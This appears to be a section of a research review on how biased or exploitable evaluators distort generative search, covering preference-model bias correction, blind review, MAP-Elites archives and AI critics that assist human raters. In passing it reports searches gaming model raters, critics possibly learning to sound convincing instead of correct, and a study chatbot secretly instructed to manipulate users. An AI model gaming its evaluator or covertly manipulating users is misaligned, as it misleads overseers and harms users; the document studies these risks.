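A bias towards one style puts every other style at a disadvantage, so correcting for it could increase variety. Suppose people give glossy pictures two undeserved points. A glossy picture with a quality of 6 then scores 8 and beats a matte one with a quality of 7. Subtracting the two points lets the matte picture win.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) study what they call "preference mode collapse", in which an image generator trained to score well on a preference model starts to make similar pictures whatever the prompt. They worked with HPSv2.1, a preference model that converts the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings and scores how closely the two point in the same direction. It tends to overrate smooth, glossy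 pictures. The researchers noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score, and looked for a more general correction of the same type.

Their method changes the prompt's embedding, e, using a learned direction, b. It first calculates

e₊ = e + b and e₋ = e − b,

and rescales both to length 1. It then scores the picture against

e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋).

To find b, they kept the generator fixed and searched for the direction that gave its pictures the highest corrected scores. They then kept b fixed and trained the generator. They did not specify which features were biases, so the method may work partly by favouring pictures like those the original generator made, which were more varied.

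To measure variety, Chen, Hu and colleagues built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that ask for particular kinds of faces, art styles, layouts and lighting or colour. Software then measures how varied the resulting pictures are. The clearest test used an existing training method, DanceGRPO, and changed only the score it trained on:

| | Original generator | After training on the usual score | After training on the corrected score |
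|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower means more variety) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.278 |
| Coverage of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.205 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.604 |
| Variety of brightness, contrast and colour | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.437 |
| Usual HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.319 |

Training on the usual score reduced variety on every measure, while training on the corrected score preserved or increased it. The model trained on the corrected score also followed prompts better on a separate test, so its variety didn't come from ignoring instructions.

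Twenty people also compared pictures made with the researchers' full method, the original generator and three rival methods. For variety of style, they chose the full method 37.3% of the time, the original generator 18.2% and one of the rivals 8.6%. This comparison is less fair because the full method trained the generator for 20 steps and two of the rivals trained it for 300, so some of the difference may come from stopping earlier.

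This is good evidence that removing a bias can bring back styles the bias had suppressed, but not much evidence about real novelty. The software measures coverage of art styles by finding the closest match to each generated picture in a collection of existing paintings and estimating how much of the collection the generator could match. A generator that imitated many old styles would therefore score high, and inventing a new style would not raise its score.

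### When appearance is the contribution

The glossy picture lost two points because they were undeserved. If gloss is part of what makes a picture good, the picture deserves those points, and subtracting them is a mistake. A glossy picture with a true quality of 8 would then score 6 and lose to a matte one with a true quality of 7.

Mannering and colleagues propose that scores should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Similar rules for sharpness and lighting would protect the deliberately blurry or gloomy pictures that Guo and colleagues found preference models score lower. But these rules depend on a prompt, and Picbreeder users don't write one. A user who keeps choosing symmetrical faces might be overrating symmetry at a glance, or might want exactly that. Having the user look again later is a better guide than deciding in advance that symmetry shouldn't count.

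Removing a feature can do more damage than subtracting its estimated effect, because evaluators never see what was lost. Stripping the layout from a poem whose lines form the shape of a bird would destroy the poem. New art is especially vulnerable because designers choose which features to remove based on what people already consider superficial. A filter for rough brushwork might have rejected Georges Seurat's paintings in the 1880s because of the small dots that made them new.

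### Hiding who made it

Scientific journals and conferences have long experience with hiding authorship. In double-blind review, unlike single-blind review, reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, describe an earlier experiment in which 119 reviewers read the same invented manuscript. Those who could see the names of its supposed authors, two former presidents of a surgeons' academy, were more likely to recommend it.

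Sun and colleagues studied ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018. Average scores fell for papers by the most cited third of authors and didn't change significantly for the rest. Acceptance decisions didn't change significantly, probably because many of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. Reviewers also disagreed more, perhaps because they could no longer rely on the same famous names. The study compared different years without randomisation, so other changes at the conference could have contributed.

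Randomised evidence is also mixed. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* describes a field study that gave 530 real conference submissions both kinds of review. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) calls its answer more complicated than many people expect.

*Does blind review slow down science?* quotes an argument by the legal scholar Richard Posner that hiding authors' names might make reviewers harsher on risky work. Readers are more willing to take a strange idea seriously when they know its author has done good work before, so a famous scientist can risk proposing one. When the name is hidden, reviewers have to judge the idea without that reassurance.

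Consistent with this worry, papers rejected under double-blind review at ICLR received fewer citations over two years than papers rejected under single-blind review. Sun and colleagues take this mainly as a sign that reviewers had become better at spotting weak papers. But they acknowledge that reviewers might instead have become harsher on novel papers, which often take longer to attract citations. Two years of citation data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

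Hiding names could instead help unfamiliar ideas from people without a reputation. The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024) reports that visible names may favour authors from wealthier, English-speaking countries. Reviewers also don't always penalise novelty. The University of Michigan School of Information describes a study in which journals were more likely to accept more novel manuscripts, although study co-author Misha Teplitskiy notes that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage earlier, when nobody knows whether they will work. Boudreau and colleagues studied grant proposals at that early stage and found that reviewers marked down the most novel ones without seeing any names. Anonymity therefore doesn't prevent a penalty for novelty, but the study doesn't show whether it makes the penalty larger.

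A fairly simple experiment could settle whether Posner's argument applies to a search too. It would randomly show or hide where each candidate came from, such as a well-known researcher or a popular line of pictures, and measure the candidates' novelty separately. If hiding the origin hurts unfamiliar candidates more than familiar ones, the argument applies.

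## Diversity requirements and quality-diversity archives

Designers can hide or subtract a surface feature only after someone has noticed that it misleads people. A diversity requirement doesn't need that diagnosis, because it limits how much of the search any one kind of candidate can take over, whether that kind is winning because it is good or because evaluators overrate it.

### Three ways to require diversity

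*Novelty search* ignores ratings. It measures how different each candidate is from the most similar earlier ones and breeds from the most different. The search can't exploit ratings it doesn't use, but it can fill up with random static. Some versions therefore also require every candidate to meet a minimum standard of quality.

A *diversity bonus* adds a reward for difference to the proxy score S:

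total = S + w × D.

Here D is the candidate's distance from earlier ones and w is the weight of the bonus. Suppose an overrated style scores 9 and has become so common that its D is close to 0, while an unusual candidate scores 6 and has a D of 2. The unusual candidate wins only if w is above 1.5. If the search then finds a version of the overrated style that scores 12, w must be above 3. But at that weight, a screen of static with a score of 1 and a D of 5 would total more than 16 and beat both.

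A *quality-diversity archive* avoids this trade-off by sorting candidates by kind and comparing scores only within each kind, so it never adds the two quantities. The overrated style therefore doesn't compete with the unusual candidate. The archive would also keep the working gearbox from the earlier example, because it outscores the forty similar ones that jammed.

### How MAP-Elites works

The best-known method of this kind is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. An elite is the best candidate found so far of its kind. The method has six steps:

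1. The designer chooses descriptors, which are the properties along which candidates should differ. For a walking robot, these might be height and weight.
2. The designer divides the range of each descriptor into intervals, which produces a grid of cells.
3. The program generates some initial candidates and puts each one in the cell that matches its descriptors.
4. The program picks an occupant of the grid at random and alters it to make a new candidate.
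5. It measures the new candidate's descriptors to find its cell, and obtains its score.
6. If the cell is empty, the new candidate moves in. If the cell already has an occupant, the new candidate replaces it only by scoring higher.

The program then repeats steps 4 to 6, often thousands of times. Coverage is the share of cells with an occupant, and the quality-diversity (QD) score is the sum of the occupants' scores.

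Suppose people use this method to breed pictures, with three subjects and two levels of brightness. They judge most pictures accurately but overrate bright faces by four points. The table shows the score of the best picture in each cell, followed by its true quality in brackets:

| | Dark | Bright |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 6 (6) | 9 (5) |
| Animal | 7 (7) | 6 (6) |
| Landscape | 5 (5) | 8 (8) |

Without cells, a search that kept its six top-scoring pictures would soon hold six bright faces with an average quality of 5, because it can produce any number of near copies that score 9. Cells limit the bright face to one place out of six. The average quality is then about 6.2, the average gap between score and quality falls from 4 points to 0.7, and the bright landscape, the best picture, survives. The program also picks parents at random, so only about a sixth of the new pictures will descend from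 the bright face.

This protects the archive, but anyone who takes the single top-scoring picture from the grid will still get the bright face.

### What cells can't prevent

In that example, people overrated the pictures in only one cell. If they overrate gloss instead, the search can add gloss to dark animals and bright landscapes alike, and in time every cell may hold a glossy picture.

Cells do leave each winner with fewer rivals, which reduces both its error and its quality. In the earlier arithmetic, where quality and error varied equally, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates scored 2.29 points above its quality on average. If the same candidates are spread evenly over 50 cells, the highest-scoring of the 20 in each cell scores only 1.32 points above its quality, but its quality also drops from 2.29 to 1.32. Unless the cells differ in quality or in how badly people misjudge them,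 generating only 20 candidates would have produced an equally good winner.

MAP-Elites can even help collect exploits. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017), in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, note that researchers have used it to produce images that fool neural networks.

A designer who suspects that people overrate gloss can make gloss a descriptor, so that matte pictures compete only with other matte pictures. Unlike subtracting the effect of gloss from the scores, this doesn't require the designer to estimate the size of the effect or decide whether it is a mistake, although someone still has to identify gloss as a possible problem.

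The search can exploit the descriptors too. If a program classifies the pictures, it might count a bright face with a small cow in one corner as an animal. If that picture scored 9, it would replace a picture of a real animal that scored 6 in the cell for bright animals. The grid would look as varied as before, but two of its cells would hold bright faces.

### Learning the descriptors from people

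Brightness is easy to measure, but people often can't say which differences matter to them. They may still be able to say which of two pictures is more like a third. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; first released in October 2023) turned such judgments into descriptors.

Their method represents each candidate as a point in a space with a few dimensions, and each dimension serves as a descriptor. Suppose an evaluator decides that B is more like A than C is. The program then adjusts the space to reduce

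max(0, m + distance(A, B) − distance(A, C)),

where m is a fixed margin. If m is 1 and the two distances are 2 and 2.5, the result is 0.5. It reaches zero once C is at least 1 farther from A than B is. The program asks for more judgments as the search goes on, because the differences between poor early candidates may not be the ones that matter between good ones.

In the experiments, the answers to these questions came from software rather than people, despite the method's name. In two robot tasks, a program computed them from the robots' true positions. For pictures, they came from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgments of similarity.

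In the robot tasks, the archive lost some of the variety that the search had found. A search for different robot arm positions found solutions in 77.3% of the true cells when it used learned descriptors, and in 79.5% when it used the true positions as descriptors. But with learned descriptors, the final archive covered only 59.9% of the true cells. In a maze task, the search reached 51.3% of the true cells and kept 27.2%. The learned descriptors had apparently put solutions with different positions in the same cell, which could keep only one of them.

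Ding and colleagues compared pictures from their archive with ordinary image-generator outputs that another model had rated as the best matches for the prompt. In a blind study, 50 people judged the archive's set more diverse 66.7% of the time and the ordinary set 24.8%. They preferred the archive's set by 58.4% to 31.9%. When the prompt described two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, they judged the archive's set more accurate by 52.8% to 40.6%, probably because greater variety made it more likely that some pictures got both objects right. This is decent evidence that people notice and like the variety, but they judged whole sets, so it doesn't show whether the archive contained fewer overrated pictures.

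*Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, DivHF, first released eight days before Ding and colleagues' work. A person picks the two most similar of three candidates and the two most different. The researchers tested DivHF on simulated walking robots, aiming to find many ways to walk so that a damaged robot could switch to another. In these tests, a program again gave all the answers in place of a person, based on how much of the time each foot touched the ground.

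DivHF learned from 25,000 sets of three, which would take a person about 69 hours to judge at ten seconds each. That person would probably become tired and inconsistent long before finishing. The experiments show that the method can recover a known descriptor from perfectly consistent answers, but not that people's answers would be consistent enough or that people would look past surface features. For example, someone who judges pictures mainly by background colour would produce an archive that varies mainly in background colour.

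### Letting a language model fill the grid

Also in 2023, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues) used language models for every part of MAP-Elites. One model wrote new texts based on examples from the archive. Another rated their quality and measured descriptors such as whether a story was closer to romance or horror. To rate a text, the model answered a yes-or-no question about the text's quality or relevance, and the probability it gave to "yes" was used to calculate a score between 0 and 1. The tasks included writing opinions about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician.

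By the model's own scores, the archive easily beat searches without cells. Six people, all co-authors or colleagues, then read some of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text. These are the averages for three of the methods:

| Method | Human rating (1–5) | QD score from human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated writing from fixed examples, with no search | 4.13 | 0.767 |
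| Search for quality alone | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Quality-diversity archive | 3.90 | 0.772 |

Searching for quality alone produced worse texts than not searching, as would be expected if the search exploited the model's ratings. The archive avoided much of this loss but hardly improved on the method without a search. Each average covers only 15 texts, so the differences are uncertain. The human QD score used three broad categories, while the model's used 20 cells, so people may have missed some of the archive's variety.

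Human and model ratings generally rose together, but among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1, a higher score no longer went with a higher human rating. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the generator had found phrasings that raised the model's score without improving the text. MAP-Elites is especially vulnerable to this because it replaces the occupant of an archive cell for even a tiny gain in score.

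Readers gave an average rating of 3.9 to the results of searches that began with human-written texts, and 2.2 to those that began with the model's own texts. The archive filled its cells in both cases, and the model's QD scores did not clearly separate the two, even though readers disliked the texts from the second.

In another version, the quality score was the similarity between a text and a short description of the topic, as measured by an embedding model. The top-scoring texts came to resemble the description itself. In four matched comparisons, readers gave them average ratings of 1.3 to 2.3, compared with 1.7 to 4.3 when a language model provided the quality score.

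The descriptors worked better than the quality scores. The model agreed with a human reader about a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two human readers agreed. But the choice of descriptors could distort the stories. When the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

Today's language models write and judge much better than those of 2023, so the ratings in these experiments are poor evidence about current models. But the weakness hasn't disappeared. In Yang and Shi's 2026 experiment, a search steered by Claude Opus produced hypotheses that scored higher but were less often true.

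### Car designers and their galleries

A grid of good, varied candidates can also give a human designer options to choose from. Walton, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?*, tested this with the Genetic Car Designer, an online tool for designing simple two-dimensional cars. A physics simulation scores each car by how far it travels in 30 seconds. Users can edit cars themselves or choose cars for the program to test or breed from.

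The tool offered four galleries of earlier cars. Three used MAP-Elites, each with 12 cells that sorted cars by wheel speed, wheel size or body shape. The fourth, a control, showed cars picked at random. The researchers recorded 808 sessions in August and September 2022, though some people may have had more than one. In half the sessions, the user just let the program run.

In the other half, users who looked at a gallery improved on their best starting car by an average of 373%, compared with 197% for those who looked at none. But their sessions lasted about 23 minutes instead of 9, which gave the user and the program more time to find improvements. People who were enjoying themselves may have stayed longer and opened more galleries.

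Among users who chose cars from the galleries, each MAP-Elites gallery supplied 15–23% of the selections and the random gallery supplied 9%. Users may have chosen the MAP-Elites cars for their higher scores rather than for the galleries' diversity, since a MAP-Elites gallery contains the best car from each cell, while a random one includes many failures. Comparing the MAP-Elites galleries with a gallery of the 12 highest-scoring cars would have separated the two explanations.

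Walton and colleagues then gave 12 engineering students a fixed 40 rounds with one MAP-Elites gallery and one random gallery, without saying which was which. Everyone who selected cars from the galleries chose more from the MAP-Elites one, but the students' improvement was not significantly related to how they used either gallery. When asked to compare the two, four students mostly favoured MAP-Elites, five mostly favoured the random gallery and three were divided. One student who favoured the random gallery had deliberately picked cars that performed badly in order to explore new ideas. MAP-Elites discards such cars whenever it has a better one for the same cell, even though people can learn from them.

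The 2024 version concludes that neither study gives convincing evidence that MAP-Elites suggestions help more than random ones. The revised version, *From Metrics to Meaning*, puts more weight on the finding that people who viewed galleries were more engaged and produced better car designs. The original conclusion is safer because both versions use the same data, and these people's longer sessions could explain their better designs.

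### Does novelty help a search succeed?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, looked for a link between novelty and success in searches where language models generate the candidates. They ran 15 models on eight tasks, such as planning short routes, packing items into bins and finding equations that fit data. Automatic measures, rather than people or model judges, scored all of the candidates, about 72,000. They measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate.

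How often a search improved on its best result so far, usually by a small amount, predicted how good its final result would be, but average novelty did not. On a route-planning task, for example, Mistral-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro started out about equally good. Mistral-7B kept producing very different routes without much progress, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gradually concentrated on one region and kept improving.

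Rounds with more novel candidates were more likely to produce a new best result, but only when the candidates in that round stayed fairly close together. Rounds whose good candidates were spread over distant regions produced fewer improvements. This is a problem for quality-diversity archives, which spread good candidates out on purpose.

However, the spread of candidates may not have held these searches back. A model that can't improve a good route may try something else, in which case its failure causes the novelty. The researchers did have a second model, worse at making improvements, write some of the candidates, and results fell sharply on two of three tasks. But this changed how well the search refined its candidates, so it didn't isolate the effect of spreading them out.

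The searches also bred only from the top fifth of candidates by score, so an unusual candidate had to score well immediately to have offspring. A MAP-Elites archive would have let it survive in its own cell while the search improved it. The study is therefore better evidence against rewarding novelty for its own sake than against keeping separate cells. The models date from around 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at developing unusual candidates.

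### New, or only different?

Filling a grid guarantees that candidates differ along the chosen descriptors, but they may still be alike in most other ways. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) argues that the best solutions in different cells are likely to share much of their design, just as successful species do. For example, a search for fast robots of different heights might fill every cell with the same design at different sizes.

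Bradley and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite poems to fill an archive, a grid of five genres (such as haiku and sonnet) and five tones (such as dark and romantic). The new poems drew on the imagery of the starting poem, which described fields of green waves. The researchers also used GPT-4 to judge the results, and found that the archive did about as well as asking GPT-4 for poems of randomly chosen genres and tones. People who already know which kinds of variety they want may be able to ask for them directly.

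A grid doesn't measure difference from earlier human work, and none of these studies checked for it. So the evidence supports only the claim that requiring diversity produces differences along the chosen axes, and that people sometimes notice and like those differences.

An archive may still lead to real novelty indirectly. Most of Picbreeder's top-rated pictures had parents outside the top-rated group, and an archive's cells give such parents a better chance of surviving than a single ranking does. This is probably the best argument for quality-diversity archives in a human-steered search. It is also a reason to choose parents from the whole grid, as MAP-Elites does, rather than only from the highest-scoring cells.

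Cells protect an unfamiliar candidate only if it is in a different cell from the favourites. Suppose a search for ulcer treatments in 1980 had one cell for drugs, one for surgery and one for diets. Reviewers might have given an acid-reducing drug an 8 and an antibiotic a 3, and the archive would have dropped the antibiotic. A separate cell for drugs that kill bacteria would have kept it, but few people then would have thought of creating one.

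Smaller cells make this kind of loss less likely, but they require more ratings. A grid with ten intervals on each of two descriptors has 100 cells, so rating 20 candidates per cell takes 2,000 ratings. A third descriptor with ten intervals raises this to 20,000. In practice, people can rate enough candidates only for a coarse grid. A finer grid needs a model to do most of the rating, and the search can then exploit the model's errors in every cell.

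## Giving evaluators critiques

In critique assistance, a person rather than a model rates the candidates. A second system, the critic, points out possible flaws in a candidate, and the person decides how much weight to give them. This differs from an automatic verdict, where the system itself accepts or rejects the candidate, and from debate, where two systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person picks a side.

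The method is based on the assumption that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. A reviewer might need an hour to discover that a long program skips the last item in a list, but only a minute to confirm it once someone points out the line. The programming judges in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment relied on a few simple tests of their own, and a critic could have suggested an input that made the program fail.

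The premise fails when confirming a flaw takes as much work as finding it. A critic can write "This method will break down on larger datasets" in seconds, but checking the claim may take weeks. Some flaws are also hard to pinpoint. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that a real bug can span many lines of a program and be hard to explain simply.

### Critics for summaries and code

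Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story.

People then looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. People found this flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones valid, so people weren't accepting whatever the model suggested.

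Critiques also lowered people's average rating of model-written summaries, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of seven. Most of the extra flaws people found were minor, so part of the drop may come from noticing more small faults rather than judging the whole summary better.

When a critic reports no flaws in a candidate, that is only weak evidence that the candidate is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could detect flaws in answers with how well they could describe them. The models seemed to detect some flaws that they did not state, and larger models did not clearly narrow this gap. Larger models were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. But Saunders and colleagues don't know whether this improvement would continue if reinforcement learning trained both the answers and the critiques, which is closer to what happens in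 a search.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code called CriticGPT. They worked in four steps:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and writes down what the bug is.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered program.
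4. A preference model learns from these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well with it.

The critic is also trained with RLHF, so it could learn to sound convincing instead of being right. The planted bug reduces that risk because the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique should mention.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

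### More bugs, more false alarms

Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more invented ones. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated many critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest

preference model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises three passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises six. The shorter critique has the higher total when k = 0.1 (2.3 against 2.0), but the longer one does when k = 0.3 (3.2 against 2.9). McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance would be best for training a model, because comparing them would have required a separate training run for each.

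Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's alone and reported fewer false bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote without help.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit because the critic had picked out the answers most likely to have problems, but human reviewers had clearly missed many problems.

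None of this shows that critiques make a search produce better candidates. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model after training, but they did not train one to test this. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If every evaluator sees the same critic's comments, they will all share its blind spots, which a search can exploit.

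### When people follow the critic's mistakes

A critic can mislead people who would have judged correctly alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how this depends on what the critic shows. People checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The critic, an AI assistant, had searched the web for evidence on each sentence, quoted some of it, reasoned about it and reached a verdict.

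The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Its verdicts on them were right only 60.5% of the time, which was worse than unaided people. One group of raters worked alone, and nine others each saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows how they compared with the unaided group:

| What raters saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
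|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict, evidence and reasoning | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Arguments for both verdicts (debate) | No significant change | No significant change |

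The quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. When the assistant was right, raters with the evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the assistant was wrong, raters with the evidence were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. A verdict with reasoning raised accuracy more, to around 85%, when the assistant was right, but it also lowered accuracy the most when the assistant was wrong.

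Debate neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because raters ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest form, and nobody had trained the assistant to argue both sides. This result is therefore poor evidence against debate in general.

The benefit of evidence disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing raters the assistant's full output made them less accurate. A regular Picbreeder user may likewise need less help than a first-time visitor.

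People also didn't have to check every sentence. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict when it was confident and had people judge the rest with evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the assistant alone. They chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain may be slightly smaller elsewhere. Some selection like this seems necessary, because spending 20 seconds reading a critique of each candidate would add 100 minutes over 20 rounds of 15 candidates.

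Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern on a wider range of questions, from general knowledge to detecting deception. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

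The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. With fewer than 200 questions, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit when the model was wrong, but people mostly improved by adopting correct suggestions, not by catching mistakes. They also anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. The participants were not experts, and experts might have caught more mistakes.

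Xu and colleagues also tried having the model divide each question into smaller ones and pass the difficult parts to people. This did not help detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model asked about the gardening advice but not whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. A critic can make the same mistake by carefully checking details that have little to do with why a candidate misleads people.

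### Labels for manipulation

A critic can also warn people about the persuasion tactics in a text. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. In one group, a notice appeared after the chatbot's third reply, warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked manipulative replies, and users could open a label to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive.

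On a scale from 0 to 100, people who didn't see the labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's belief, while people who saw them moved 3.3. This large effect depended on unusually good labels, which showed the tactic the chatbot had to plan before each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried using a language model to detect the tactics from the text, it barely agreed with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. A search would rarely have access to such a plan, and there may be no plan if nobody has told the generator to manipulate anyone.

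Nobody in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so the study can't show how much good advice the labels would make people reject. A warning that made people distrust all advice could have produced the same result. This matters for a search because evaluators need to accept good outputs as well as reject manipulative ones. A poem about grief, for example, may work by emotional appeal, and labeling that appeal "emotional pressure" could lead evaluators to mark the poem down for one of its strengths.

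### Errors that people can check

Good critiques can also keep people from rejecting sound candidates. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied court cases in which someone had not responded to a claim for unpaid debt. An AI assistant checked the claim against seven legal requirements and quoted the passages that supported its conclusions. Sixty-six law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant.

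Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement on average and took about a quarter less time. The gains were largest when they had to find one fact in many pages, as the premise predicts. One requirement concerned the amount of the debt when the lender wrote it off. When students working alone rejected a case on this point, they were right 30% of the time, compared with 57% for students with the assistant. Only 14 of the 204 reviews involved a real defect of this kind, so the figures are rough, but the assistant evidently did not improve accuracy by making students reject more cases.

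The legal assistant gave verdicts and explanations as well as evidence, a combination that harmed Jain and colleagues' raters when their assistant was wrong. A likely reason the overall result was better here is that the legal assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, while Jain and colleagues deliberately chose sentences on which their assistant did worse than people. The students caught most of the legal assistant's mistakes but still over-relied on it in a few cases, accepting mistakes that unaided students had avoided.

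The law also told the students exactly what counted as a defect. Critiques of new ideas are often less definite, as three invented examples show:

| Critique | How an evaluator could check it |
|---|---|
| "The program crashes when the list is empty." | Run it with an empty list |
| "A 2019 paper already used this method." | Read the paper |
| "This idea is unlikely to lead anywhere." | No quick way |

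The last is a critique of merit, which works much like a verdict with reasoning attached. An evaluator can't confirm it by looking at the candidate, so they must trust either the critic or their own first impression.

A critique that cites an earlier paper can expose a reworded copy, much as experts can when told to look for plagiarism. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that one system correctly judged the novelty of 81% of 32 ideas by comparing them with earlier literature. But accurate citations don't guarantee a sound conclusion. Sternlicht and colleagues found that related papers misled some of the judges they tested, and that a judge can be stable on human-written ideas but unreliable on generated ones. Designers should therefore test critics on the kind of candidates the search produces.

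### When being unfamiliar looks like a flaw

The studies of critics for summaries, code, facts and legal claims measured accuracy or reliance, not novelty, but there are still good reasons to expect flattening.

A critic trained on known defects learns what people have already recognised as wrong. It may mistake a deliberate omission of a standard step in a program for an error. Suppose a search produces 900 familiar candidates and 100 unfamiliar ones, and 20% of each group have a serious flaw. The critic flags 80% of the flawed candidates in both groups, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound familiar candidates and 40% of the sound unfamiliar ones. If evaluators reject everything it flags, the share of flawed candidates falls from 20% to about 5%, and the overall false-alarm rate is only 8.5%. These overall figures look good, but the search has lost 32 of its 80 sound unfamiliar candidates.

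Even an accurate list of errors can have this effect, because it leaves out the value of a new direction. Suppose an evaluator would give a familiar design 6 and a new one 7, but takes off a point for each fault the critic lists. If the familiar design has one fault and the new one has three, the familiar design now leads 5 to 4. All three faults may be real, but the next few rounds might fix them. Because a candidate in a search is also a possible parent, its descendants matter too, and a list of its present faults is little guide to what they could become.

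People may be especially receptive to such complaints. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which people associated novelty with impracticality even when they said they valued creativity. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists marked down novel AI-generated ideas and preferred ideas resembling their own. In two field experiments on research grants, evaluators saw other people's scores before finalizing their own. According to a passage quoted by Roberto, negative information influenced them more than comparable positive information, which may help explain why novel projects struggle to get funding. A critic that only lists faults gives evaluators the kind of information they already weigh most heavily.

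Limiting the critic to checkable errors should reduce flattening, but people often check a claim against what is already accepted. In the early 1980s, a critic might have objected to treating ulcers with antibiotics on the grounds that bacteria can't survive in stomach acid. A reviewer who looked this up would probably have found experts who agreed. Only an experiment could have shown the objection was wrong.

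### The nearest tests with new ideas

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, came closest to testing critiques on people choosing among new ideas. They ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that supports projects addressing social problems. According to the paper's 2024 version, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 proposals for making health care fairer, using both measurable criteria and subjective ones.

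MIT Solve reports that AI help brought reviewers' evaluations closer to those of experts, especially for novices. It also warns that persuasive explanations may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. This warning directly supports the worry about flattening, but it doesn't measure how many good ideas were lost. Closer agreement with experts is little reassurance, because the expert reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition marked down the most novel proposals.

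*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) concerns AI-written assessments of research papers' novelty. People compared these assessments with an expert's review on reasoning, verdict, evidence and depth of analysis. This comparison can show whether an assessment resembles an expert's, but not whether reading it would help someone else choose better papers.

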